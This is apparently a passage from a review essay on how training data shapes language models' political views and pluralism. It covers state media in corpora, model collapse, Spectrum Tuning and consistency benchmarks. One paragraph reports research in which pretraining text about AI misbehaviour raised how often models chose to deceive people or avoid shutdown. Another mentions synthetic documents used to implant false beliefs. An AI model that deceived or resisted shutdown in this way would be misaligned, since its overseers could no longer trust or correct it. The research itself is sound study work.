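State media matter more in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. For Chinese the share is 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text on the web. State media also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but these all come from independent broadcasters, so a high share does not by itself indicate control.

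*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for Chinese. In CulturaX, another public corpus, 1.64% of Chinese documents matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned some political leaders or institutions. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li, Haider and colleagues counted pages at the outlets' own web addresses, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for shared five-word sequences, which can also find reprints on other sites. If reprints explain much of the difference, a list of state outlets will miss most of the state's text.

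To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further pre-trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated documents. After only 6,400 documents, when asked in Chinese about China's politics, the new model gave answers more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. If the documents had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

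This is evidence that the documents caused the difference in answers, because the two models differed only in the extra training, and no post-training came between the documents and the answers. The size of the effect is less certain for ordinary models, because documents at the end of training may affect a model more than the same documents scattered among trillions of tokens, where other authors' text follows them.

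The evidence for commercial models is indirect. In 2023 and 2024, Waight and colleagues gave such models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3 to 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text, and newer models have since completed them at substantially higher rates. The models had therefore almost certainly trained on the phrases, but the test can't show how much the phrases influenced their opinions.

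### Answers that change with the language of the question

A text's language is a cue to its source that the author cannot leave out. Suppose two countries claim the same island. In each country's language, 95% of the texts assign the island to that country, and the two languages supply equal amounts of text. The corpus as a whole is evenly divided, but a model asked in either language will probably be about 95% confident that the island belongs to that language's country, because the language of the question indicates which group of authors to predict. Neither answer alone reveals the disagreement, and by the working definition of belief the model holds two incompatible beliefs.

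A 2024 study led by Bryan Li found that language models answer questions about territorial disputes differently in different languages. Li, Haider and colleagues built on this work by comparing how Russian and Ukrainian state media cover Crimea. They found that Russian outlets emphasize who controls territory in practice, while Ukrainian outlets emphasize internationally recognized borders. When models could consult a country's state media while answering questions about territorial disputes, their answers moved toward that country's claims, most of all when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. This shows that text in a prompt can change a model's answers, but not how much of the difference between languages comes from training.

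Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in answers about China's leaders and institutions. Nine people compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without being told which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favorable in 75.3% of cases. The difference also appeared with questions from real users. Across 37 countries in which one language dominates, models were more favorable to the government in that language than in English where the press was less free, with little difference where the press was free.

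The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with an unfree press may also have less independent text online for other reasons. Post-training could also be a cause, because a company may train its assistant to be careful about politics mainly in English. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* raises another possibility for Chinese models, since Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A favorable answer from such a model might reflect the company's restrictions more than the corpus.

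*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared models' ratings of political figures and faces the same difficulty. A company's home region affects its choice of training text, the languages its model supports and its moderation policies, and outsiders can rarely separate their effects. The pre-training experiment shows that state media can produce the pattern, but not how much of the pattern in any commercial model comes from state media.

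### Many texts from one generator

One language model can write thousands of articles in different styles and under different names, all of which depend on what that model learned. Readers may think many authors wrote them, and a method that counts documents may overcount the authors too. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, for example, a single model wrote all the documents that gave another model false beliefs.

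Repeated training on a model's own output can also unintentionally narrow the range of claims. Suppose 1% of texts make a rare claim about a battle, and a model learns that share exactly. It then writes 50 texts about the battle, and the next model trains on no other text about it. The probability that none of the 50 makes the rare claim is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. If none does, the next model has no text from which to learn the claim. A claim with a 20% share would almost never disappear in one round.

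For a question with two answers, let *p* be the share of the first answer. Two texts drawn at random disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If each model writes *n* texts for the next, the expected disagreement after one round is

2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − 1/*n*).

With 50 texts per round, disagreement falls by an average of 2% each time and halves in about 34 rounds. The average share of each answer stays the same, so the process favors neither side, but the texts in the next corpus become more likely to agree on one answer by chance. Computer scientists call this loss of variety through repeated training "model collapse."

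A low temperature speeds up the loss and makes it consistently favor the majority. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60% majority becomes 69% of the generated text, then 84% and 96% in the next two rounds. Keeping the original text slows the process or stops it. If half of each new corpus is the original 60/40 text and half is from the latest model, the majority's share of the corpus rises only to 75% and stays there. These calculations assume perfect learning and no selection, so they do not predict what happens to a commercial model, whose developers filter generated text and may ask for variety.

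Models from different companies may also be less independent than they look. Levine and colleagues observe that modern models are closely related because nearly all of them learned from the web, either directly or by training on the output of models that did. If five assistants agree, their answers may all come from the same corpus.

### Changing the mix of views

The most direct way to study homogeneity is to change the mix of views in a corpus and see what happens to the model, but most work on politics compares existing corpora instead. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) examines 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. The researchers searched five public corpora for documents about each case and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score every document from 1 (strongly against the court's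 decision) to 5 (strongly for it). They then asked eight models about each case 30 times and compared the answers with the corpora and with surveys of the American public.

The cleanest test came from two versions of OLMo, an open model whose exact training corpus the researchers knew. Their answers correlated with that corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with survey answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's answers correlated at 0.53 with a corpus similar to its training data and at 0.48 with Democrats' answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

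These correlations cover only 32 cases, and they do not isolate the effect of a model's own training text. OLMo's answers also correlated significantly with two corpora it had not trained on, possibly because the corpora had similar political leanings. Most other models' answers did too. The scoring may have inflated the correlations, because one of the models under test also scored the documents. When the researchers scored a sample of 80 documents by hand, their scores correlated with the Llama model's at 0.68. An average score also does not show how much authors disagree. A corpus of neutral documents and a corpus split between fierce supporters and fierce opponents can both average 3.

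All eight models had gone through post-training, but Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' leanings and their post-training text. They also cite earlier work suggesting that post-training shifts political opinions only slightly. However, according to Li, Haider and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that even small amounts of ideologically slanted post-training text can shift a model's positions, including on topics the text does not cover.

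In 2025, Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. The first trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth on the filtered text plus invented documents in which they behaved well. The invented documents made up about 1% of a later stage of pre-training. All four models then went through the same post-training.

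The researchers gave the models scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. With no special instructions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 46% of the time. The model with added documents about bad behavior chose it 60% of the time, and the model with added documents about good behavior chose it 35% of the time. Filtering alone helped less than filtering combined with good examples.

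The models had identical post-training, so the mix of text caused the differences between them. Post-training made those differences smaller, but when the researchers trained the models further on coding and multiple-choice questions, the two trained on unfiltered text returned to roughly the rates they had shown before post-training. The effect may be smaller in unfamiliar situations, because the researchers based the invented documents on many of the test questions. To check for this, they based no documents on 1,503 of the 4,174 questions.

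### What a homogeneous corpus gains and loses

Agreement removes one source of contradictions. If every author gives the same consistent ranking, no circular majorities can arise, and the model has fewer conflicting texts to memorize. Careful selection can also make a corpus more accurate. In the earlier example of the bridge, only 30% of texts gave the correct date. An editor who kept only those texts would raise the model's probability for that date from 0.3 to 1.

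That gain depends on the editor being right. Suppose editors choose the correct side of 90% of disputed questions and delete everything on the other side. A model that matches frequencies will be certain of every answer, though one in ten will be false. If the editors instead left one dissenting text in ten on every question, the model would still favor the same answers, but with 90% confidence, which is how often the editors are right.

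Deleting the dissent also makes the remaining errors harder to find. The false answers may be consistent with each other, so a consistency check will not expose them. The model can't learn which sources tend to be right when others are wrong, because they never disagree in its training data. Even a reader who suspects an error can't get the opposing argument from the model if no author in the corpus made it.

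The Geodesic researchers did not recommend that developers remove discussion of AI from their corpora, for a similar reason. They expected that a model trained without it would understand the risks of AI much less well, making it less useful to people who study those risks or make policy about them. Adding good examples had also worked better than filtering, and it can leave the record of disagreement in place.

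## From a diverse corpus to pluralism in outputs

Dissenting text in a corpus affects users only if the dissent reaches the model's answers. Those answers are pluralistic when they include several reasonable views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism, and a model can have one without the others.

### Three forms of pluralism

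Suppose a town is debating whether to close its main street to cars. Of its residents, 60% are in favor and 40% are against.

- **Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If many people asked this model about the street, it would answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time.
- **Overton pluralism** means that a single response presents all the reasonable answers. The model would set out the case for closing the street and the case against it. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.
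- **Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully adopts a view when a user requests it. If a user asked for the opinion of a shopkeeper whose customers arrive by car, the model would raise the objections that such a shopkeeper would raise.

These forms can conflict. A model that always presents both cases does not match the town's 60/40 split, because no resident answered "both", while a model that matches the split shows only one side to a resident who asks once. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that each form therefore needs its own evidence. For example, a model that changes its answer on request may still produce a caricature of the shopkeeper, so a test of steerable pluralism must compare its answer with what real shopkeepers think.

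### The argument from a diverse corpus

It is tempting to think that a model trained on many authors will express many views. The argument has four premises:

1. The corpus contains many views.
2. Pre-training preserves them in the model.
3. Post-training preserves them too.
4. So does the rule by which software picks words from the model's probabilities.

If all four hold, the outputs will contain many views.

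Large corpora contain many views on most disputed questions, but rarely in the proportions that people hold them, because some people write much more than others. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general-purpose assistant should match, and there is no obvious answer.

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, but it preserves views only roughly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models, which have had only pre-training, as "somewhat" aligned with the opinions in their training data. In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared five base models with survey answers from several countries. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answer shares are identical and grows as they overlap less. The models' distances were 0.36 to 0.43 from American respondents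 and 0.33 to 0.47 from Japanese ones. The two groups of respondents were only 0.26 apart, so every model was farther from both groups than they were from each other. Part of this gap probably exists because people who answer surveys differ from people who write on the web. The models were also fairly small or old and may have struggled with multiple-choice questions.

### What post-training changes

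Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "yes" to the question about the street. A model that answers "yes" with probability *q* earns an average reward of

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*,

which is highest at *q* = 1. The cross-entropy score used in pre-training would be best at 0.6. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model, which keeps *q* below 1. In the standard form of this penalty with a weight of 0.1, the best odds for "yes" are 1.5 × e^(0.2/0.1), or about 11 to 1. A 60% majority among raters has then become a probability of 0.92.

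Supervised fine-tuning, another common part of post-training, trains the model to imitate example conversations. It uses the cross-entropy score, so it still rewards frequency matching, but the text to match is a small collection written to a common standard. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured how much the meaning of a model's outputs varied. In the Qwen and Llama families, this variety increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among post-trained models. Variety also fell as the number of post-training examples grew. The larger models had presumably learned more from the original corpus, but they had also learned the narrow range of the examples more thoroughly.

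The loss also appears in opinions. In the roadmap's survey comparison, post-training increased the distance between Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and American respondents from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance for Google's Gemma from 0.36 to 0.52. Models moved away from the human answers in every comparison except one, in which GPT-3 took a personality questionnaire. That comparison is doubtful because the researchers could not confirm that the two versions of GPT-3 were the same model before and after post-training.

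Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, repeated the test with newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on seven datasets, most of which consisted of human responses. Post-trained versions matched the target distribution worse than base versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama, whose post-trained version did better on a dataset of random draws from an urn.

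Post-training can increase Overton pluralism while reducing distributional pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) asked Llama 2 models contested yes-or-no questions, five times each, and classified the answers. The base model mostly gave one side. The post-trained model presented both sides much more often, and its five answers were more alike. A user who asked once would therefore have seen more of the disagreement after post-training. However, presenting both sides is easy when a question has only two, and the classification did not measure whether the answers included the best arguments for each.

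How much diversity a model loses also depends on how it is trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity. On a creative writing task, two models with conventional post-training fell from 6.9 effectively different kinds of story to about 2.6. But their stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the model that had skipped supervised fine-tuning kept nearly all its diversity and won only about half. On school mathematics, one fine-tuned model kept 36% of the base model's diversity and got 92% of answers right. Measured diversity can fall because a model gives fewer wrong answers, so a fall is not always a loss of pluralism.

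Decoding can remove the variety that remains after post-training, because greedy decoding would give every resident the majority's answer. Post-training and a low temperature also reinforce each other. If post-training has raised the probability of "yes" to 0.92, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.99.

### Why the right proportions are not enough

Even if every step preserved the proportions, the model might still express views that nobody holds. Suppose the town must also decide whether to sell the car park behind the main street. The 60% who want to close the street want to keep the car park, so that visitors can park there and walk. The 40% who want to keep the street open would sell the car park, since people can park on the street. Each camp's two answers are consistent with each other.

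A model could match the town on both questions by drawing each answer separately, or by drawing a camp first and then giving that camp's answers.

| Pair of answers | Residents | Each answer drawn separately | Camp drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street, keep the car park | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| Keep the street open, sell the car park | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| Close the street, sell the car park | 0% | 24% | 0% |
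| Keep the street open, keep the car park | 0% | 24% | 0% |

In both model columns, 60% of answers favor closing the street and 40% favor selling the car park, so checking one question at a time would show no difference between the models. But the model that draws each answer separately gives a mixed pair 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and half of those pairs would leave visitors with nowhere to park. With five linked questions, it would give a mixed set 91% of the time.

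As in the three-author example, earlier answers can keep a model consistent within one conversation, but not across separate ones.

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents have run into this problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that a simulated public must reproduce the correlations between questions as well as the answers to each one. If people who value family highly also tend to value respect for authority, simulated people should too. However, the paper compares correlations between groups' average answers, and those averages can be right even if individuals within each group mix the camps' answers.

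Other tests look at individuals. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) used experiments in which people choose between options with several features. Models matched fairly well how often people chose each feature, but did not consistently reproduce the combinations they chose. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares models with a simple program that draws each answer separately, and with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that also preserves the correlations between answers. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that such a copula, with no language model, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

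Models can also overstate how closely people's views on different questions are related. The same review describes a study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were more strongly correlated than those of real philosophers. In the town, a few residents might want both the open street and the car park, perhaps because they run a delivery business. A model that always gave one camp's full set of answers would not represent these residents.

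*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses one fine-tuned model to estimate how often people give each answer and another to estimate which answers occur together, then combines their estimates. This made the relationships between answers to different questions more accurate without reducing accuracy on single questions, though the results still differed from human data.

A model can sample a camp first only if it has learned what the camps are. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine small open models could infer one of a person's opinions from others. It used votes by 5,775 members of a debate website and scored predictions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to agreement and disagreement. With no information about the person, the average score was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. Age, religion and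 similar details raised it to 56.0%, earlier opinions to 56.5%, and both together to 57.8%. The best model reached 63.5%. Personal details helped most with politics and religion, while earlier opinions helped more with subjects such as sports.

These modest scores suggest that models of this size capture only part of how beliefs occur together. People are also hard to predict, so a perfect score is impossible. Other groupings may work better than demographic ones. In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) grouped people by short descriptions of the values behind their judgments. These groups predicted their judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups.

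### Similarity across models

If each assistant gives a narrow range of answers, a user could try asking several. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much answers differ between models. They collected 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as requests for a slogan or a product description, and sampled 50 responses to each from 25 models. They converted the responses to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured similarity on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2.

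For 79% of combinations of model and request, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto word for word, and models from different companies shared whole phrases. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. The researchers don't determine the cause, which could be pre-training data, post-training or training on other models' output.

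Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that responses to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format and tone. They instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. When the original study tested a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share. The effect is therefore smaller under a fairer comparison, but it does not disappear.

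The critics also read the metaphors instead of relying on embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of their newly collected responses and in 90.2% of a set from the original researchers. The other responses used a variety of rarer images, whereas the original paper had described a single second cluster. Neither team had a comparable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small human sample, but they suspected that language models had written most of it. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have matched the frequency of the metaphor in their training text.

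Models can, in principle, be compared fairly with people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a study of book reviews in which Majer and colleagues compared model outputs with equally large samples of human writing.

Similarity between slogans is also only indirect evidence about beliefs. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) provides more direct evidence by measuring epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in models' outputs. It found that this diversity has generally increased over time, and that it increased further when models retrieved documents while answering. On country-specific subjects, models' claims reflected English-language knowledge more than local-language knowledge. The increase in diversity is encouraging, but scattered errors also make claims more varied, so accuracy needs to be measured too.

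### Restoring the range

Rewording the prompt is the easiest remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts on 15 models and 12 subjects, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more responses were too obscure to classify.

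Spectrum Tuning changes post-training. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, in which many answers are valid or people differ, including survey responses, personal preferences and draws from random distributions. Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several answers from the same source in random order. The model learns only from predicting the answers. For the first answer, the model has only the description, so its best strategy is to match the whole distribution of answers. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to narrow down whose answers it is predicting. When the source is one person's survey responses, this resembles picking a camp at random and then answering as its members would.

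The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure related to the distance used earlier, between each model's answers and human answers on a collection of international opinion surveys. Lower values are better.

| Model | Base version | Conventional post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
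| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Spectrum Tuning improved on the base version in ten of 21 comparisons, matched it in ten and did worse in one, so it mostly avoided the damage of conventional post-training. Base models are also awkward to use because they put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

The researchers also asked for 100 answers to each of 22 open-ended tasks with checkable rules. Given only a task description, the Spectrum-Tuned Gemma produced 40.5 different valid answers on average, while the other two versions averaged at most 6.2. The advantage persisted at temperatures from 0.5 to 10.

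To measure steerable pluralism, researchers tested whether models could use a few examples to predict what a particular source would say next. Conventional post-training reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. It harmed calibration more than accuracy. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, conventional post-training lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points. With Spectrum Tuning instead, accuracy was 42.6% and the gap was 0.6 points.

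Spectrum-Tuned models generally did worse on standard tests of ability than conventionally post-trained ones, and they often ignored instructions such as "in five words". The researchers suggest that giving the single best reply and covering the range of replies may fundamentally conflict, in which case developers might need separate models for each. The researchers tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

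Other methods aim at Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models trained on different communities' text each contribute a perspective and another model summarizes them. The 2026 paper instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. One advantage of separate community models is that each can keep its own beliefs consistent before the summary combines them.

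### Stable positions under opposed framings

A model that can express many views may have no steady view of its own. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests for consistency with about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. Another language model then rates how compatible the positions in the two responses are, from 0 to 100. A model scores well if it defends the same side both times or stays neutral both times.

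Scores varied widely among models from 2025 and earlier. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 68.8, while the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 19.5. A pair of refusals counts as full agreement, and Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals. But refusals seem to have played a smaller role, since by their own figures, leaving out every pair that contains one would raise Claude Haiku 3.5 to about 71 and leave GPT-5 at about 19. Haiku also said it lacked information in 18% of its responses, which may have helped it stay consistent.

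The base model GLM-4.5-Air scored lowest, at 7.4, while its post-trained version scored 34.4. The base model's score is about the same as the judge gave to deliberately contradictory test pairs. One would expect this from a model that predicts authors, because a text that begins by explaining why sweatshops are beneficial probably comes from someone who thinks they are.

A low score can therefore be interpreted in two ways. A model that argues for either side on request has steerable pluralism if the user wanted an argument. If the user wanted the model's own judgment, the same behavior means that the answer depends on how the user phrased the question. The benchmark's prompts ask the model to explain why "you believe" something, which could be either request. A clearer test would ask for the best case for each side in one set of prompts and for the model's own assessment in another. A good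 model would change its answer only in the first set. Even a perfect score would not show that the model's values were good, as Gupta and colleagues point out, because a model can be consistently wrong.

### Pluralism against accuracy and coherence

How much pluralism is desirable depends on the question. On a settled factual question, such as whether the earth is round, a model whose answers matched the proportions in its corpus would sometimes output that it is flat. An Overton-pluralistic answer could give flat-earth arguments undeserved respect, a problem called false balance. The 2024 roadmap tries to prevent this by limiting the Overton window to reasonable answers, meaning those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or substantial public support. It calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds agree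 with it. The second condition is risky where authors share an error, so verification has to outweigh agreement for settled facts. Otherwise, if nearly everyone misdated the bridge in the earlier example, the wrong date would count as correct.

Open factual questions have a right answer that nobody has yet established. Suppose that, given the evidence, there is a 70% chance that closing the street would reduce traffic across the town. A model that answered "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time would be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of such cases. A model that always gave the more likely answer would be right in 70%. Better still, a model could state the 70% chance, so that every user knows how uncertain the answer is. Proportional answers make sense here mainly when someone wants to know what a population believes, for example to test a survey.

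The share of authors on each side is also a poor estimate of the chance that each side is right, since some authors know more than others. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate method gives each voter a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that voter's chance of being right. A traffic engineer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a resident who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the engineer outweighs five such residents but not six. This strongly supports giving experts more weight, provided that someone has a record of who was right. Without one, a model may mistake agreement with the rest of the corpus for expertise. The formula also gives too much weight to engineers who share the same errors.

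No such record can exist for a value dispute. The engineer can estimate how many cars will use other streets, but has no special authority on whether a quieter main street is worth a longer drive. Proportional answers avoid giving everyone the majority's view, but they advise a single resident poorly because chance decides which side that resident reads. An Overton-pluralistic answer suits advice better, and it can include how much support each side has.

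Sometimes a user needs a single considered view. A council that asks for a plan cannot use a random choice between two plans, and a coherent view is easier to check and criticize than a collection of separate majority opinions. Sorensen and colleagues describe methods for choosing such a view, ranging from maximizing average satisfaction to maximizing the satisfaction of the worst-off person. These methods can lead to different plans. For example, if 60% of residents support closing the street, they might rate a full closure 10, an open street 0 and a weekend closure 5.5. If opponents reverse the first two ratings but also rate a weekend closure 5.5, the averages are 6 for a full closure, 4 for an open street and 5.5 for a weekend closure. Maximizing the average favors the full closure, while maximizing the lowest rating favors the weekend closure. Choosing between the methods is a value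 judgment, and when a model gives the same recommendation to millions of people, that judgment is made for all of them.

A model can be coherent without settling the dispute. Self-training tends to drop someone's view, but a model could instead keep each camp's beliefs consistent and present them side by side. The council would then read about two options, a closed street with a car park and an open street without one, and how many residents want each.
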